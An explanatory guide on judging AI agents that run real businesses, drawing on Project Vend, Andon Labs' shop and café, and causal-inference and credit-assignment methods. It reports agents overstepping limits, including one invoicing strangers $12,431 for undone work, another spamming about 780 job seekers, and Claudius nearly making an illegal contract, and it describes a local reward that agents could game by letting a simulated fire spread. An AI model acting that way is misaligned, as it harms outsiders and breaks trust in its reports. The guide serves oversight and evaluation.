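The MMM-Bench losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish. Another company's trial suggests that this is a serious omission. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents had $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing and spent about $360 on purchases and about $2,800 on model use, or $400 per agent. The models and set-up differed from Andon Labs', but if each MMM-Bench business had also spent $400 on model use, the average loss would have risen from $183 to $583.

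The same thing happened on a smaller scale in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. An agent took charge of an existing phone app for 24 hours, gained five users and no new revenue, and lost $447. Only $99.50 of that came out of its budget, and the rest was presumably the cost of the model.

A small budget does not limit the harm an agent can do to other people either. In the seven-agent trial, where each agent had only $300 to lose, one invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. Another agent collected about 780 email addresses of job seekers from an online forum and sent them unwanted messages. Andon Labs' ban on uninvited messages would have ruled out much of this. For a trial in the members' shop, the committee should limit whom the agent may contact and what it may promise, as well as what it may spend.

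### A shop and a café after half a year

Andon Labs' two larger ventures opened in April 2026 and are past their opening weeks. Both were still losing money at the latest report.

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, started with $100,000. By mid-September it had $60,000 left, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the AI model, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). At a loss of $8,000 a month, the remaining money would last seven or eight months, but the lease runs for three years. The loss may slow, since the early months probably include opening costs.

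It is also unclear how much of the shop the agent runs. One employee told the magazine IEEE Spectrum, "It's almost like I'm running the store", and described the AI as having a checklist. He sometimes ignores its requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. A trial should record when staff help, correct or ignore the agent, since if a shop does well because its staff ignore the agent, its success is not a reason to give the agent more authority.

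Reports on the café in Stockholm show that early results can mislead. In mid-May, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). The same month, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the café had taken in about $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time costs, so the low balance did not prove that the café was failing. By November the evidence of failure was stronger. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days customers spend no more than the model costs to run, which leaves nothing for coffee, rent or wages.

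Some of the café's mistakes would have been easy to find beforehand. The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered so late that the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), an Andon Labs staff member blames the agent's limited memory, because old orders drop out of the text that the model can read. A backtest that presents one day at a time would miss this fault. Running the agent beside a human manager for a few weeks would probably have caught it by the second or third order for gloves.

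Neither venture can be compared with a human-run equivalent, so we can't tell from Andon Labs' results how a person would have done with the same premises and budget. Many new cafés lose money in their first year even under experienced managers. The cost of the model is easier to judge, because a human-run café would not have it. That café would pay a manager's salary instead, which may well be higher, so a fair comparison should include both costs and what each buys.

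### The gap between simulation and practice

Agents did far better in the same company's simulations. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models finished with average balances of between $9,235 and $15,515. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance, and its successor came first in the real trial, though it sold nothing there.

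The simulation leaves out much of what makes a new business hard. A simulated machine has customers from the start, and the agent has to buy, stock and price goods for them. The MMM-Bench agents had to think of something people wanted and then find those people, and advertising used up their money. The shop and the café also have to pay rent and wages, which are a large part of why both lose money, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a summary of a post by the company. Andon Labs expects both to become profitable as models improve.

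The same summary contains the best evidence that simulation has some value. The real vending machine in Anthropic's office lost money at first, when its agent gave goods away and turned down good deals, but newer models were running such machines at a profit by the end of 2025. That business closely resembles the simulated one, with a fixed site and nearby customers. A committee can therefore put some weight on a simulation that closely matches the job it wants the agent to do, but should put much less on a high score in a different business. Before relying on any simulation, it should run last year's decisions through it and check whether it reproduces last year's sales.

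### Conditions for widening authority

The committee at the members' shop could agree to give an agent more authority only when all of these conditions hold:

- The committee wrote down what would count as success before the test began, including what it would do if the result fell in between.
- In the backtest, the agent saw only what was available at the time and beat both a simple rule and the volunteers' own decisions. The committee looked at the difficult cases separately, so that easy ones could not hide them.
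- The agent then ran beside the volunteers for at least two months, and somebody read every large disagreement and recorded who seemed to be right.
- In the live trial, it did better than doing nothing and better than people doing similar work. The figures include the cost of the model, refunds, and the hours that volunteers spent checking and correcting it.
- The trial lasted long enough for the slowest important result to appear. For bread this takes a few weeks, but for prices it means waiting until members have renewed in January.
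- The agent stayed within its mandate, told no lies to members or suppliers, and left nobody outside the shop worse off through its mistakes.
- Volunteers have stopped the agent at least once, as a drill, and run the shop without it for a day.
- The model and instructions are the ones that passed. If the supplier replaces the model, the agent goes back to the backtest.
- The new authority is one step larger, such as ordering milk as well as bread, and has its own expiry date.

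## Finding out what a decision caused

The effect of a decision is the difference between the outcome and what would have happened without the decision (the counterfactual). In March, profit at the members' shop rose from £4,000 to £6,000. If it would have reached £5,700 without the rise in fresh food prices, the price rise added £300. If it would have reached £6,400, the price rise cost the shop £400, even though profit went up by half that month.

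The accounts contain only the £6,000. The figure for March under a different decision is always an estimate, because nobody can observe it. How much of that estimate is guesswork depends mostly on what the committee arranged before the decision.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The easiest way to estimate a decision's effect is to assume that nothing would have changed without it. One reason this fails is confounding, where something else influences both the decision and the outcome. If the agent raises the price of ice cream in hot weeks, the records will show high prices and high sales together, although the heat caused both.

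In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents spent a week buying and selling the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees in an office market. Employees who had told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more for each item sold, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher than the others. After Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the gain shrank to about $1, which could easily be chance.

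Grants are prone to the same problem, because committees like to fund projects that are already doing well. *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, a thread on the forum of the DAO Optimism, reports that projects seemed to attract more deposits in the three months after a grant. After adjusting for each project's earlier growth, the researchers found that this growth appeared to explain the increase.

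Regression to the mean can mislead a committee even when nothing outside the shop has changed. Suppose weekly profit varies by chance around an average of £1,000, and the committee rewrites the agent's instructions after a week at £600. The next week will probably be near £1,000 whatever the committee wrote, so the new instructions will seem to have added about £400. If the committee instead gives the agent more freedom after a week at £1,400, the extra freedom will seem to have reduced profit. The long-run average is a better baseline than the week that prompted the change.

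When an organisation makes several changes at once, it is hard to tell what each one caused, even with accurate figures. Optimism ran several programmes at the same time to attract deposits, and an employee of its foundation warned in *Season 8 Intent* against crediting all the growth to one of them. Anthropic described the changes to its office shop in enough detail to show the same problem there.

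### Project Vend

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put a Claude Sonnet 3.7 model, nicknamed Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

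Claudius lost money. A customer offered it $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what they cost, then sold them at a loss. It also gave discount codes to many of the people who asked. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic. Claudius announced a plan to end the codes but was offering them again within days.

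The second phase went much better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart of weekly results with heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October to December. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) lists what had changed in the meantime:

- Models: Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 replaced Sonnet 3.7.
- Tools: Claudius got a system for tracking customers and orders, a stock list that showed what each item had cost, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a way to collect payment before ordering.
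- Required procedures: Claudius had to research the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting them.
- A supervising agent: "Seymour Cash" set sales targets and ruled on financial requests.
- A specialist colleague: "Clothius" designed and ordered custom clothing and gifts, which left Claudius to concentrate on food and drink.
- Customers: Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

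This list is incomplete. Anthropic also rewrote the instructions, added a second machine in San Francisco and opened shops in New York and London. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, which made it much easier to earn a profit on tungsten cubes. The changes came at different times and overlapped, and Anthropic acknowledges that the phases were not clearly separated.

With so many changes, observers can credit whichever one they favour. The consultancy Enterprise DNA wrote that the supervising agent "made the economics work", but Anthropic, which had the data, suspected that it might have made things worse.

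### The supervisor's record

After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items by half, but the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled. Seymour approved roughly eight in every nine of Claudius's requests to be lenient with a customer, and turned down more than a hundred.

A refund usually costs more than a discount, because the shop gives up the whole price. Suppose a typical discount costs the shop $3 and a refund costs $15. If the shop went from 100 discounts and 20 refunds to 20 discounts and 60 refunds, its total cost would rise from $600 to $960. If it started with only 5 refunds, the same proportional changes would leave it with 20 discounts and 15 refunds, and the cost would fall from $375 to $285. Anthropic published the proportional changes but not the starting numbers, so the total cost could have risen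 or fallen.

Anthropic said that the shop may have become profitable "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it". If the better model, tools and procedures added $500 a week to profit and the CEO reduced it by $100, profit would still rise by $400 a week.

Other evidence supports Anthropic's suspicion. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, the Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund recalled that Seymour would start out strict, then agree to an exception after Claudius described a customer's difficult situation. Seymour was also probably at work before the steady profits began in October, since one of its messages refers to a third-quarter sales target. This timing is only weak evidence, because a good supervisor might also take months to have an effect.

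Anthropic thinks the required procedures were among the most effective changes. This is plausible, because careless quotes had caused many of the losses and researched quotes were higher. But Anthropic had no comparison for the procedures either, and the newer models might have quoted more carefully without them. Backlund said that with later models, Claudius is less likely to set prices too low, so it has less need of a supervisor. The supervisor's effect therefore depends on the model it supervises, and even an accurate measurement from 2025 might not apply now.

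### A trial that would have told

Anthropic could have found out what the supervisor, Seymour, contributed by randomly choosing when it took part and keeping the model, tools and procedures fixed. Seymour ruled on more than 900 requests, enough for a useful trial.

Anthropic would assign each customer to one of two groups by coin flip. Seymour would rule on requests from the first group, and Claudius would decide the second group's requests alone, under the same written rules. After two months, Anthropic would compare profit per customer after deducting discounts, refunds, credits and gifts. A trial that counted only discounts would have missed the rise in refunds. Assigning customers is also better than assigning single requests, because someone who fails to get a discount on Monday may ask for a refund on Friday.

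Colleagues talk to each other, so a customer who heard about a better deal in the other group might complain until Claudius matched it, which would make the groups' treatment more alike. The trial also would not measure the effect of Seymour's targets and messages, because they influenced how Claudius treated everyone. To measure that effect, Anthropic could switch Seymour on or off for whole weeks at random, and remove its messages from Claudius's notes in the weeks without it.

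In Project Deal, Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly gave each employee an agent based on either Claude Opus 4.5 or a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with equal odds. Employees with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. The price figures may overstate the advantage somewhat, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

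The employees barely noticed the difference between the models. They rated the fairness of deals at 4.05 with Opus and 4.06 with Haiku, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. A committee that asks members whether they are happy with an agent may therefore miss differences in how well agents serve them.

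### What to record at the time

A decision is hard to judge later if nobody wrote down what it was supposed to do. Arbitrum, for example, ran programmes that made large payments to attract users. *The Arbitrum Incentives Detox* quotes Krzysztof Urbański, L2BEAT's governance lead, as saying that it was hard to measure whether the programmes had worked because nobody had set exact goals.

A decision record prevents this. For a change in the price of cheddar, it might contain:

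- Options: raise the price by 4 per cent, or leave it alone.
- Reasons: the wholesale price has gone up, and the nearest supermarket charges more.
- Forecast: a 70 per cent chance that cheddar earns more than £200 in the next four weeks if the price rises, and 45 per cent if it doesn't.
- Review dates: 1 June for sales and 31 January for renewals.
- Agent version: the model, the date of its instructions and the tools it had.
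- Chance of each option: 80 per cent for the rise and 20 per cent for no change, with the software making a random draw.

The review date should be late enough to capture the slowest effect that matters. A three-day price window, like the one in the DAO-AI study, would miss it. The agent version matters because a new model can be introduced partway through the period under review, as happened in Project Vend. The agent's stated reasons can help people check its facts, but they may not be what led the model to its choice.

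The committee can score the forecasts with a standard measure called the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Suppose the agent gave chances of 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent on four occasions, and every event happened except the third. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.49 and 0.16, and the average is 0.175. Lower is better, and an agent that always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25. If the first event hadn't happened either, the average would have been 0.375. Because one result can change the score this much, the committee needs dozens of forecasts before it can rely on it.

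An agent can score well by predicting outcomes without knowing what its decisions cause. For example, an agent that has read about the supermarket's closure can correctly forecast high profits at any price. The difference between its forecasts for the two options is its estimate of the effect, but, as with conditional markets, only the forecast for the chosen option can be tested. Random draws help because they sometimes select the option the agent thinks is worse, so its forecast for that option can be tested too.

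### Reweighting the log

Random draws also make it possible to learn from old records. Suppose the agent can cut the price of bread at five o'clock or leave it alone. It thinks a cut helps most on quiet days, so the software cuts the price with a chance of 75 per cent on quiet days and 25 per cent on busy ones. After eight days the log contains:

| Kind of day | Choice | Days | Chance of that choice | Profit per day | Weight per day |
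|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Cut | 3 | 75% | £25 | 1.33 |
| Quiet | Leave | 1 | 25% | £20 | 4 |
| Busy | Cut | 1 | 25% | £55 | 4 |
| Busy | Leave | 3 | 75% | £50 | 1.33 |

Cutting the price brought in £5 more a day on both quiet and busy days. But most of the cuts fell on quiet days, so the shop earned an average of £32.50 on days with a cut and £42.50 on days without one. Comparing these averages misleadingly suggests that cutting the price loses £10 a day.

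To correct this, the committee divides each day's profit by the chance of the choice made that day. The single busy day with a cut counts four times because it represents itself and the three busy days without one. The estimate for always cutting is (3 × 25 ÷ 0.75 + 55 ÷ 0.25) ÷ 8, or £40 a day. The estimate for never cutting is (20 ÷ 0.25 + 3 × 50 ÷ 0.75) ÷ 8, or £35 a day, which gives the correct difference of £5.

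The shop can also use the same log to estimate how rules it has never tried would have done, but only if choices were made by a real random draw. A model that reports being "75 per cent confident" in a choice has not made it with a 75 per cent chance, and might make the same choice every time. If an option had no chance of being chosen on quiet days, weighting the results cannot show how it would have done on those days. Very small chances are nearly as bad, because a day when the chosen option had a 1 per cent chance counts a hundred times, so one odd result can distort the whole estimate. The committee should also exclude from the draw any option it would regret, such as selling old fish.

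### Comparisons without a coin flip for every decision

In a randomised trial, chance makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. The shop could pick 20 of 40 similar products at random and let the agent price only those. Even then, one group's prices can affect the other's sales. If the agent makes pasta cheaper, members may buy less rice, and if rice is in the comparison group, the trial will exaggerate the benefit. Results also depend on their setting. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* repeats a warning from the management scholar Levinthal that people who run trials often neglect whether their findings would hold elsewhere. The results of a price trial in August, for example, may not hold in December.

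DAOs find it hard to randomise. Optimism's *Lessons in Causality* points out that handing out tokens or launching a feature affects a whole network at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

Staggered introduction is often easier to arrange when every department will eventually get the agent, because there is less to argue about. The committee can draw lots for the order in which the agent takes over pricing, with dairy starting in January, bread in March and vegetables in May. In February, it can compare dairy with the departments still waiting. Anthropic could have staggered the introduction of its supervisor across San Francisco, New York and London in the same way, although three sites are very few.

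The committee can use difference-in-differences when it did not control who got the change. Suppose monthly profit on dairy rose from £1,000 to £1,150 after the agent took over, while profit on bread, which volunteers still priced, rose from £800 to £880. Dairy gained £150 and bread £80, so the agent's estimated effect is £70. This assumes that dairy would also have gained £80 without the agent. If it would instead have grown by 10 per cent, as bread did, the estimated effect is only £50. The committee should check earlier months to see which assumption fits, and should distrust the method if the two departments' profits were already moving apart.

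A bad comparison can be worse than none. OpenSource Observer's *S7 Onchain Builders* evaluates payments to projects on the Superchain, a group of networks linked to Optimism. Under the heading "Outperforming the counterfactual", it reports that deposits there rose by $417 million while Arbitrum's fell by $580 million. Read literally, this means the payments increased deposits by $997 million. But without the payments, the Superchain's deposits might not have fallen as Arbitrum's did, and if depositors moved money from Arbitrum to the Superchain, the calculation counts it twice. The evaluation also notes that funded projects grew while unfunded ones shrank. The programme rewarded growth, so this would probably be true even if the payments had no effect.

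### A synthetic control for Arbitrum

When no single comparison is close enough, analysts can build one from several. This is called a synthetic control. Blockworks Research's *STIP Retroactive Analysis* used one to evaluate Arbitrum's Short-Term Incentive Program (STIP), which from November 2023 gave tokens to projects on the network so that they could attract users. The measure was the revenue Arbitrum earns from processing transactions. The analysis went through these steps:

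1. Blockworks Research collected the revenue of similar networks that were not in the programme, and smoothed it over 30 days.
2. It searched for the mix of those networks that best matched Arbitrum's revenue from August 2023 until the programme began. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to one.
3. It applied the same weights until 13 March 2024, when a technical upgrade cut fees on all these networks.
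4. It subtracted the revenue of the mix from Arbitrum's actual revenue.

For example, suppose a mix of 70 per cent of network A and 30 per cent of network B matches Arbitrum's earnings before the decision. If A later earns $100,000 a day and B earns $200,000, the mix earns $130,000. If Arbitrum earns $230,000, the decision's estimated effect is $100,000 a day.

Arbitrum earned $35.1 million over the period, $15.2 million more than the mix. Blockworks Research attributed that difference, 43 per cent of the revenue, to the programme. The tokens had cost $85.2 million. On these figures the DAO recovered 18 cents per dollar and lost $70 million, although Blockworks Research put the loss at $60 million.

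The $15.2 million estimate is uncertain. It relies on matching only three months of smoothed revenue, which many different mixes of the other networks might fit. If the programme drew users away from those networks, it lowered their revenue, and the estimate is too high. Blockworks Research describes a check in which analysts pretend that each of the other networks got the programme and see whether it shows an equally large "effect", but does not give the result in its text. With nine other networks, Arbitrum would show the largest effect by chance one time in ten even if the programme did nothing, so the check could not be very strict.

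The conclusion that revenue did not cover the cost is much safer. Even if the programme had caused every dollar of the $35.1 million, it would have recovered only 41 per cent of what it spent. The main aim was to build up the network, so revenue is only a partial measure of success, but the other gains were mostly short-lived. A later study in *ARDC Research Deliverables* found that Arbitrum's increases in market share had largely reversed.

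OpenBlock Labs' *STIP Round 1 Efficacy Analysis* makes the same programme look far better, with $13.95 of new deposits for every dollar of tokens claimed. Deposits and revenue are different measures, so the two results don't contradict each other. But OpenBlock Labs counted all growth since each project began paying out, without subtracting what would have happened anyway. Dollar totals also rise when token prices do. If a fund holds 1,000 tokens at $10 and later 1,100 at $20, its value rises by $12,000, but only $2,000 of that is new deposits. The *Grants Council Season 7 Retrospective Report* recommends counting only the new deposits.

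Arbitrum has since tried a design it could learn more from. According to Arbitrum's *DRIP Season 1*, a programme that ended in February 2026 paid about $4 million to six lending services over 12 two-week rounds, so its managers could adjust as they went. But they based the payments on performance, which again makes it hard to tell whether the money caused growth or followed it. If they had set a small part of each payment by lottery, they would have had 72 comparisons with known probabilities, one for each service in each round.

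Some evaluators give a decision a fixed share of the credit without estimating what would have happened otherwise. In *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, a critic objected to crediting a grant with half of the deposits in a project called Spark, arguing that Spark would never have launched on the Superchain without the grant. If that is right, the deposits would otherwise have been zero, so the grant caused all of them. If Spark had needed two grants, each would have caused all of the deposits, and their effects would add up to 200 per cent of the total. Splitting a joint result into shares that add up to 100 per cent requires a separate rule, such as Shapley values.

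### How many weeks it takes

Even a perfect trial can be too short. Suppose weekly profit varies around its average with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, and the committee wants to detect a gain of 5 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing an effect where there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real one (the trial's power). The number of weeks needed in each arm, with and without the agent, is

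*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (20 ÷ 5)² ≈ 251.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. One shop that alternated between the two arms would need 502 weeks, or nearly ten years. Both the agent and the shop would have changed greatly by then.

| Gain to detect | Weeks in each arm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 251 |
| 10% | 63 |
| 20% | 16 |

The weeks must also be independent. If a heatwave lasts a month, its four weeks provide little more information than one.

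Project Vend's weekly results cover about 40 weeks. If Anthropic had switched the supervisor on for a random half of them, it could have reliably detected only a gain of about 18 per cent or more, even if profit had varied by just 20 per cent. The actual results varied far more, since some weeks made a profit and others a loss. Randomising requests instead of weeks would have worked better. With 450 requests in each group, the trial could have detected a difference of about nine percentage points in the share that ended in a loss. The smallest detectable difference would have been somewhat larger if the same customers had made repeated requests.

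Successful short trials also overstate gains. With 20 weeks in each arm, a measured gain has to reach about 12 per cent to pass the usual significance test. If the true gain is 5 per cent, every trial that passes will overstate it by a factor of about two and a half or more. For this reason alone, a committee that expands an agent's authority after one impressive quarter will often be disappointed.

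Reducing the noise shortens the test more than most committees would expect. If accounting for last year's sales and the weather halves the standard deviation to 10 per cent, the shop needs 63 weeks per arm instead of 251. It can also measure something the decision affects more directly, such as unsold loaves. If two options probably differ by less than the shop could ever detect, it should choose the one that is cheaper or easier to reverse.

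A simulation can repeat a year as often as its owner can afford, but differences between agents may still be too small to detect. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182 (± $2,094) across five simulated years, and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937 (± $1,181). The $245 gap is too small, given those margins, to show which agent runs the business better.

### Decisions that come up once

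The shop makes some decisions too rarely to test in a trial, such as the two-year wholesale contract or the vote on selling to non-members. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, reviewed how organisations learn from so few cases, either by getting more out of each event or by simulating experience they never had.

Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) applies the first strategy to aviation, where accidents are very rare, by treating each one as a detailed story instead of a single data point. For the wholesale contract, the committee could record not only the final profit but also every late delivery, how the supplier handled complaints, and how many hours volunteers spent chasing orders. These records would still cover only one contract, but they can show how it led to a result. The committee could also ask the buying agent, a volunteer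 and the wholesaler to explain what happened, each without seeing the others' accounts. An agent can write twenty convincing explanations in a minute, but the committee shouldn't count them as twenty pieces of evidence, because they are all guesses about the same event.

Near misses are another source of evidence. During Project Vend, an employee proposed that the shop lock in January's onion price months ahead. Claudius and Seymour were both ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone work as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and another employee stepped in. Neither mistake lost money, so neither would appear in the accounts. Even without a control group, the two incidents showed Anthropic that nothing in the set-up reliably checked whether a new kind of deal was legal, and that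 the shop depended on a knowledgeable person happening to read the messages.

Organisations often fail to learn from such warnings. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that near misses, where luck helped prevent a failure, are harder to learn from than obvious failures. The committee could easily take the onion contract as proof that the safeguards work, because somebody did stop it. It can guard against this by asking what would have happened if that person had been on holiday.

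Simulated experience includes working through the rejected option. If the shop keeps the rejected wholesaler's quotation and checks that wholesaler's price list every quarter, it can estimate what the other contract would have cost, but it can't learn whether the wholesaler would have delivered on time. The committee can also work through events that have never happened, such as the main supplier going bankrupt in December, and check whether the agent's mandate would let it respond.

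These methods can show how something might go wrong, but not how likely it is. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that nobody can learn the probability of rare events from data without further assumptions about how such events arise. Suppose an agent has run the shop's cold store for 200 weeks without a serious failure. The chance of such a record is 51 per cent if the weekly risk of failure is one in 300, and 94 per cent if it is one in 3,000. The record fits both risks, although one is ten times the other. The committee would learn more by having an engineer inspect the cold store, or by testing the alarm, than from another 200 weeks without a serious failure.

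## Dividing credit among agents and over time

Suppose a careful trial shows that the three agents at the members' shop together add £100 a week to profit. The committee still doesn't know how much of that came from the buying agent, or from that agent's choice of supplier three months earlier. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of how groups of programs learn by trial and error, treats credit among agents and credit over time as separate problems. The shop has both problems, because each week's profit depends on several agents and on decisions they made long before.

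### Shared and local rewards

The committee could give all three agents the same score, the shop's profit. This shared score gives them no reason to work against one another, but each agent learns very little from it. *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) points out that in a good week, an agent that decided badly gets the same high score as the rest.

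A shared reward becomes a noisier measure of each agent's effect as the number of agents grows. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer describe a simulation with 168 agents and expect any one of them to learn poorly from a shared reward. If 168 agents affect a total equally and independently, each accounts for about 0.6 per cent of its variation. An agent would then need about 168 times as many weeks to measure the effect of its own choices as it would with a score that left out the other agents' effects.

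A local reward scores each agent by its own results. This gives each agent a much clearer signal, but it can set agents against each other. An agent that earns a point for each piece of waste it brings to a bin has no reason to help the other agents, or even to let them do their work. Suppose the committee at the shop scores the marketing agent by the number of items sold. The agent emails a discount code that sells 100 extra jars of honey at a loss of 20p each, so its score rises by 100 and the shop loses £20.

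A local reward can also work against the goal. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) compares several ways of scoring agents that fight a simulated fire. Its local reward gives an agent credit for each square it treats that is burning or next to a burning one. A large fire has more such squares, so an agent could earn more by letting a fire spread than by putting it out early.

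### The difference reward

The difference reward is the total minus what the total would have been without one agent:

*D*ᵢ = *G* − *G*₋ᵢ

Here *G* is the total and *G*₋ᵢ is the total without agent *i*. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives two reasons for this design. The agent cannot change *G*₋ᵢ, so it can raise its own score only by raising *G*. Subtracting *G*₋ᵢ also removes much of the noise from other agents.

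The same paper applies difference rewards to agents that choose among crowded resources. A resource with *x* users is worth *x* × e^(−*x*/*c*) to the group, where *c* is its capacity. If the capacity is six, ten users get 1.89 between them, but nine would get 2.01. Each of the ten therefore has a difference reward of −0.12, which is correctly negative because the resource has too many users. A local reward equal to the resource's value would still be positive.

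For the shop, suppose the committee somehow knows the weekly gain from every combination of buyer (B), pricer (P) and marketer (M):

| Agents at work | Extra profit per week |
|---|---|
| None | £0 |
| B | £0 |
| P | £20 |
| M | £10 |
| B and P | £60 |
| B and M | £30 |
| P and M | £40 |
| All three | £100 |

The buyer earns nothing alone because the bargains it finds, such as a crate of ripe tomatoes, go to waste unless the pricer cuts the price or the marketer mentions them in the email.

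The shop gains £100 in total. Without the buyer it would gain £40, so the buyer's difference reward is £60. Without the pricer it would gain £30, so the pricer's is £70, and without the marketer it would gain £60, so the marketer's is £40. These rewards add up to £170, which is £70 more than the shop's gain.

The extra £70 comes from counting teamwork twice. Working alone, the agents would earn £30 in total. The other £70 of earnings comes from pairs working together: £40 from the buyer and pricer, £20 from the buyer and marketer, and £10 from the pricer and marketer. Removing either member of a pair loses their whole joint gain, so each gets full credit for it.

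*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) warns that this surplus matters when agents learn from their credits. The problem seems less serious for an agent that only compares its own options, because raising its difference reward still raises the total. But it is serious for anyone who adds up the credits or pays them out as money.

Difference rewards can also be too small. If the shop ran two identical buying agents and either could do the whole job, the shop would lose nothing by removing one. Each would have a difference reward of zero, though removing both would cost the shop £60 a week.

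### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides exactly £100. It imagines the agents joining one at a time, records what each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

| Order of joining | Buyer adds | Pricer adds | Marketer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, P, M | £0 | £60 | £40 |
| B, M, P | £0 | £70 | £30 |
| P, B, M | £40 | £20 | £40 |
| P, M, B | £60 | £20 | £20 |
| M, B, P | £20 | £70 | £10 |
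| M, P, B | £60 | £30 | £10 |
| Shapley value (average) | £30 | £45 | £25 |
| Difference reward | £60 | £70 | £40 |

In effect, each pair splits its joint gain equally. The buyer gets half of £40 and half of £20, which makes £30.

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute identically get equal shares, an agent that never adds anything gets nothing, and an agent's share of two results combined equals the sum of its shares of each. Anyone who accepts these conditions has to accept the shares, but an organisation's members might reasonably reject the conditions, for example because they want to give more credit to an agent whose work was harder to replace.

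The two measures suit different decisions. Suppose the marketer costs £30 a week to run. Its Shapley value of £25 suggests that it loses money, but without it the shop would earn £40 less and save only £30. The committee should therefore use the difference reward to decide whether to keep one agent, but it can't add difference rewards together to decide whether to keep two. Dropping both the buyer and the pricer would cost the shop £90, although their difference rewards add up to £130. The Shapley value is better for sharing out a fixed sum, such as a bonus for the firms that supply the agents.

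Some training methods combine shared and individual rewards. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains a planning agent and its worker agents on a weighted combination of a shared score for the right answer, a Shapley-based credit for each agent, and a score for using tools well.

Difference rewards take much less computation than Shapley values. For 20 agents they need 21 totals, one with everybody and one without each agent. Exact Shapley values need the total for every combination of agents, which is 1,048,576 totals for 20 agents. A common shortcut for Shapley values is to average over a random sample of orders. The amount the buyer adds has a standard deviation of about £25 across the six orders above, so an average over 100 random orders would usually fall within £5 of the true value. For 20 agents, 100 orders need at most about 2,000 combinations.

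### Estimating combinations nobody has tried

The shop has probably run only with no agents and with all three, so it knows two of the eight totals. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) identifies the counterfactual total without the agent as the hard part of calculating a difference reward.

The wildfire benchmark assigns credit in two ways. One reruns a step of the simulation without the agent's action, which gives an exact answer. The other trains a second program to estimate how good each action is, then compares the estimate for the action the agent took with the average for those it might have taken. A shop can't rerun a Saturday, so it has to rely on estimates or switch agents off in randomly chosen weeks. Testing all eight combinations of agents on and off takes much longer than comparing two.

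The committee also has to decide what "without the agent" means. If volunteers would write the weekly email themselves and preserve £25 of the marketer's £40, the marketer's difference reward is only £15.

Wrong estimates can be hard to spot. Suppose the committee guesses that the pricer and marketer would earn £70 without the buyer, when the true figure is £40. The buyer's difference reward falls from £60 to £30. The Shapley values become £20, £50 and £30, which still add up to £100, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake.

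### Paying agents by Shapley value

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DAO-Agent*, designed a way for a DAO to pay AI agents by Shapley value without trusting whoever does the arithmetic. It has four steps:

1. Every combination of agents does the task away from the blockchain, and a program scores the results.
2. The system records a digital fingerprint of each output and score on the blockchain, so any later change is detectable.
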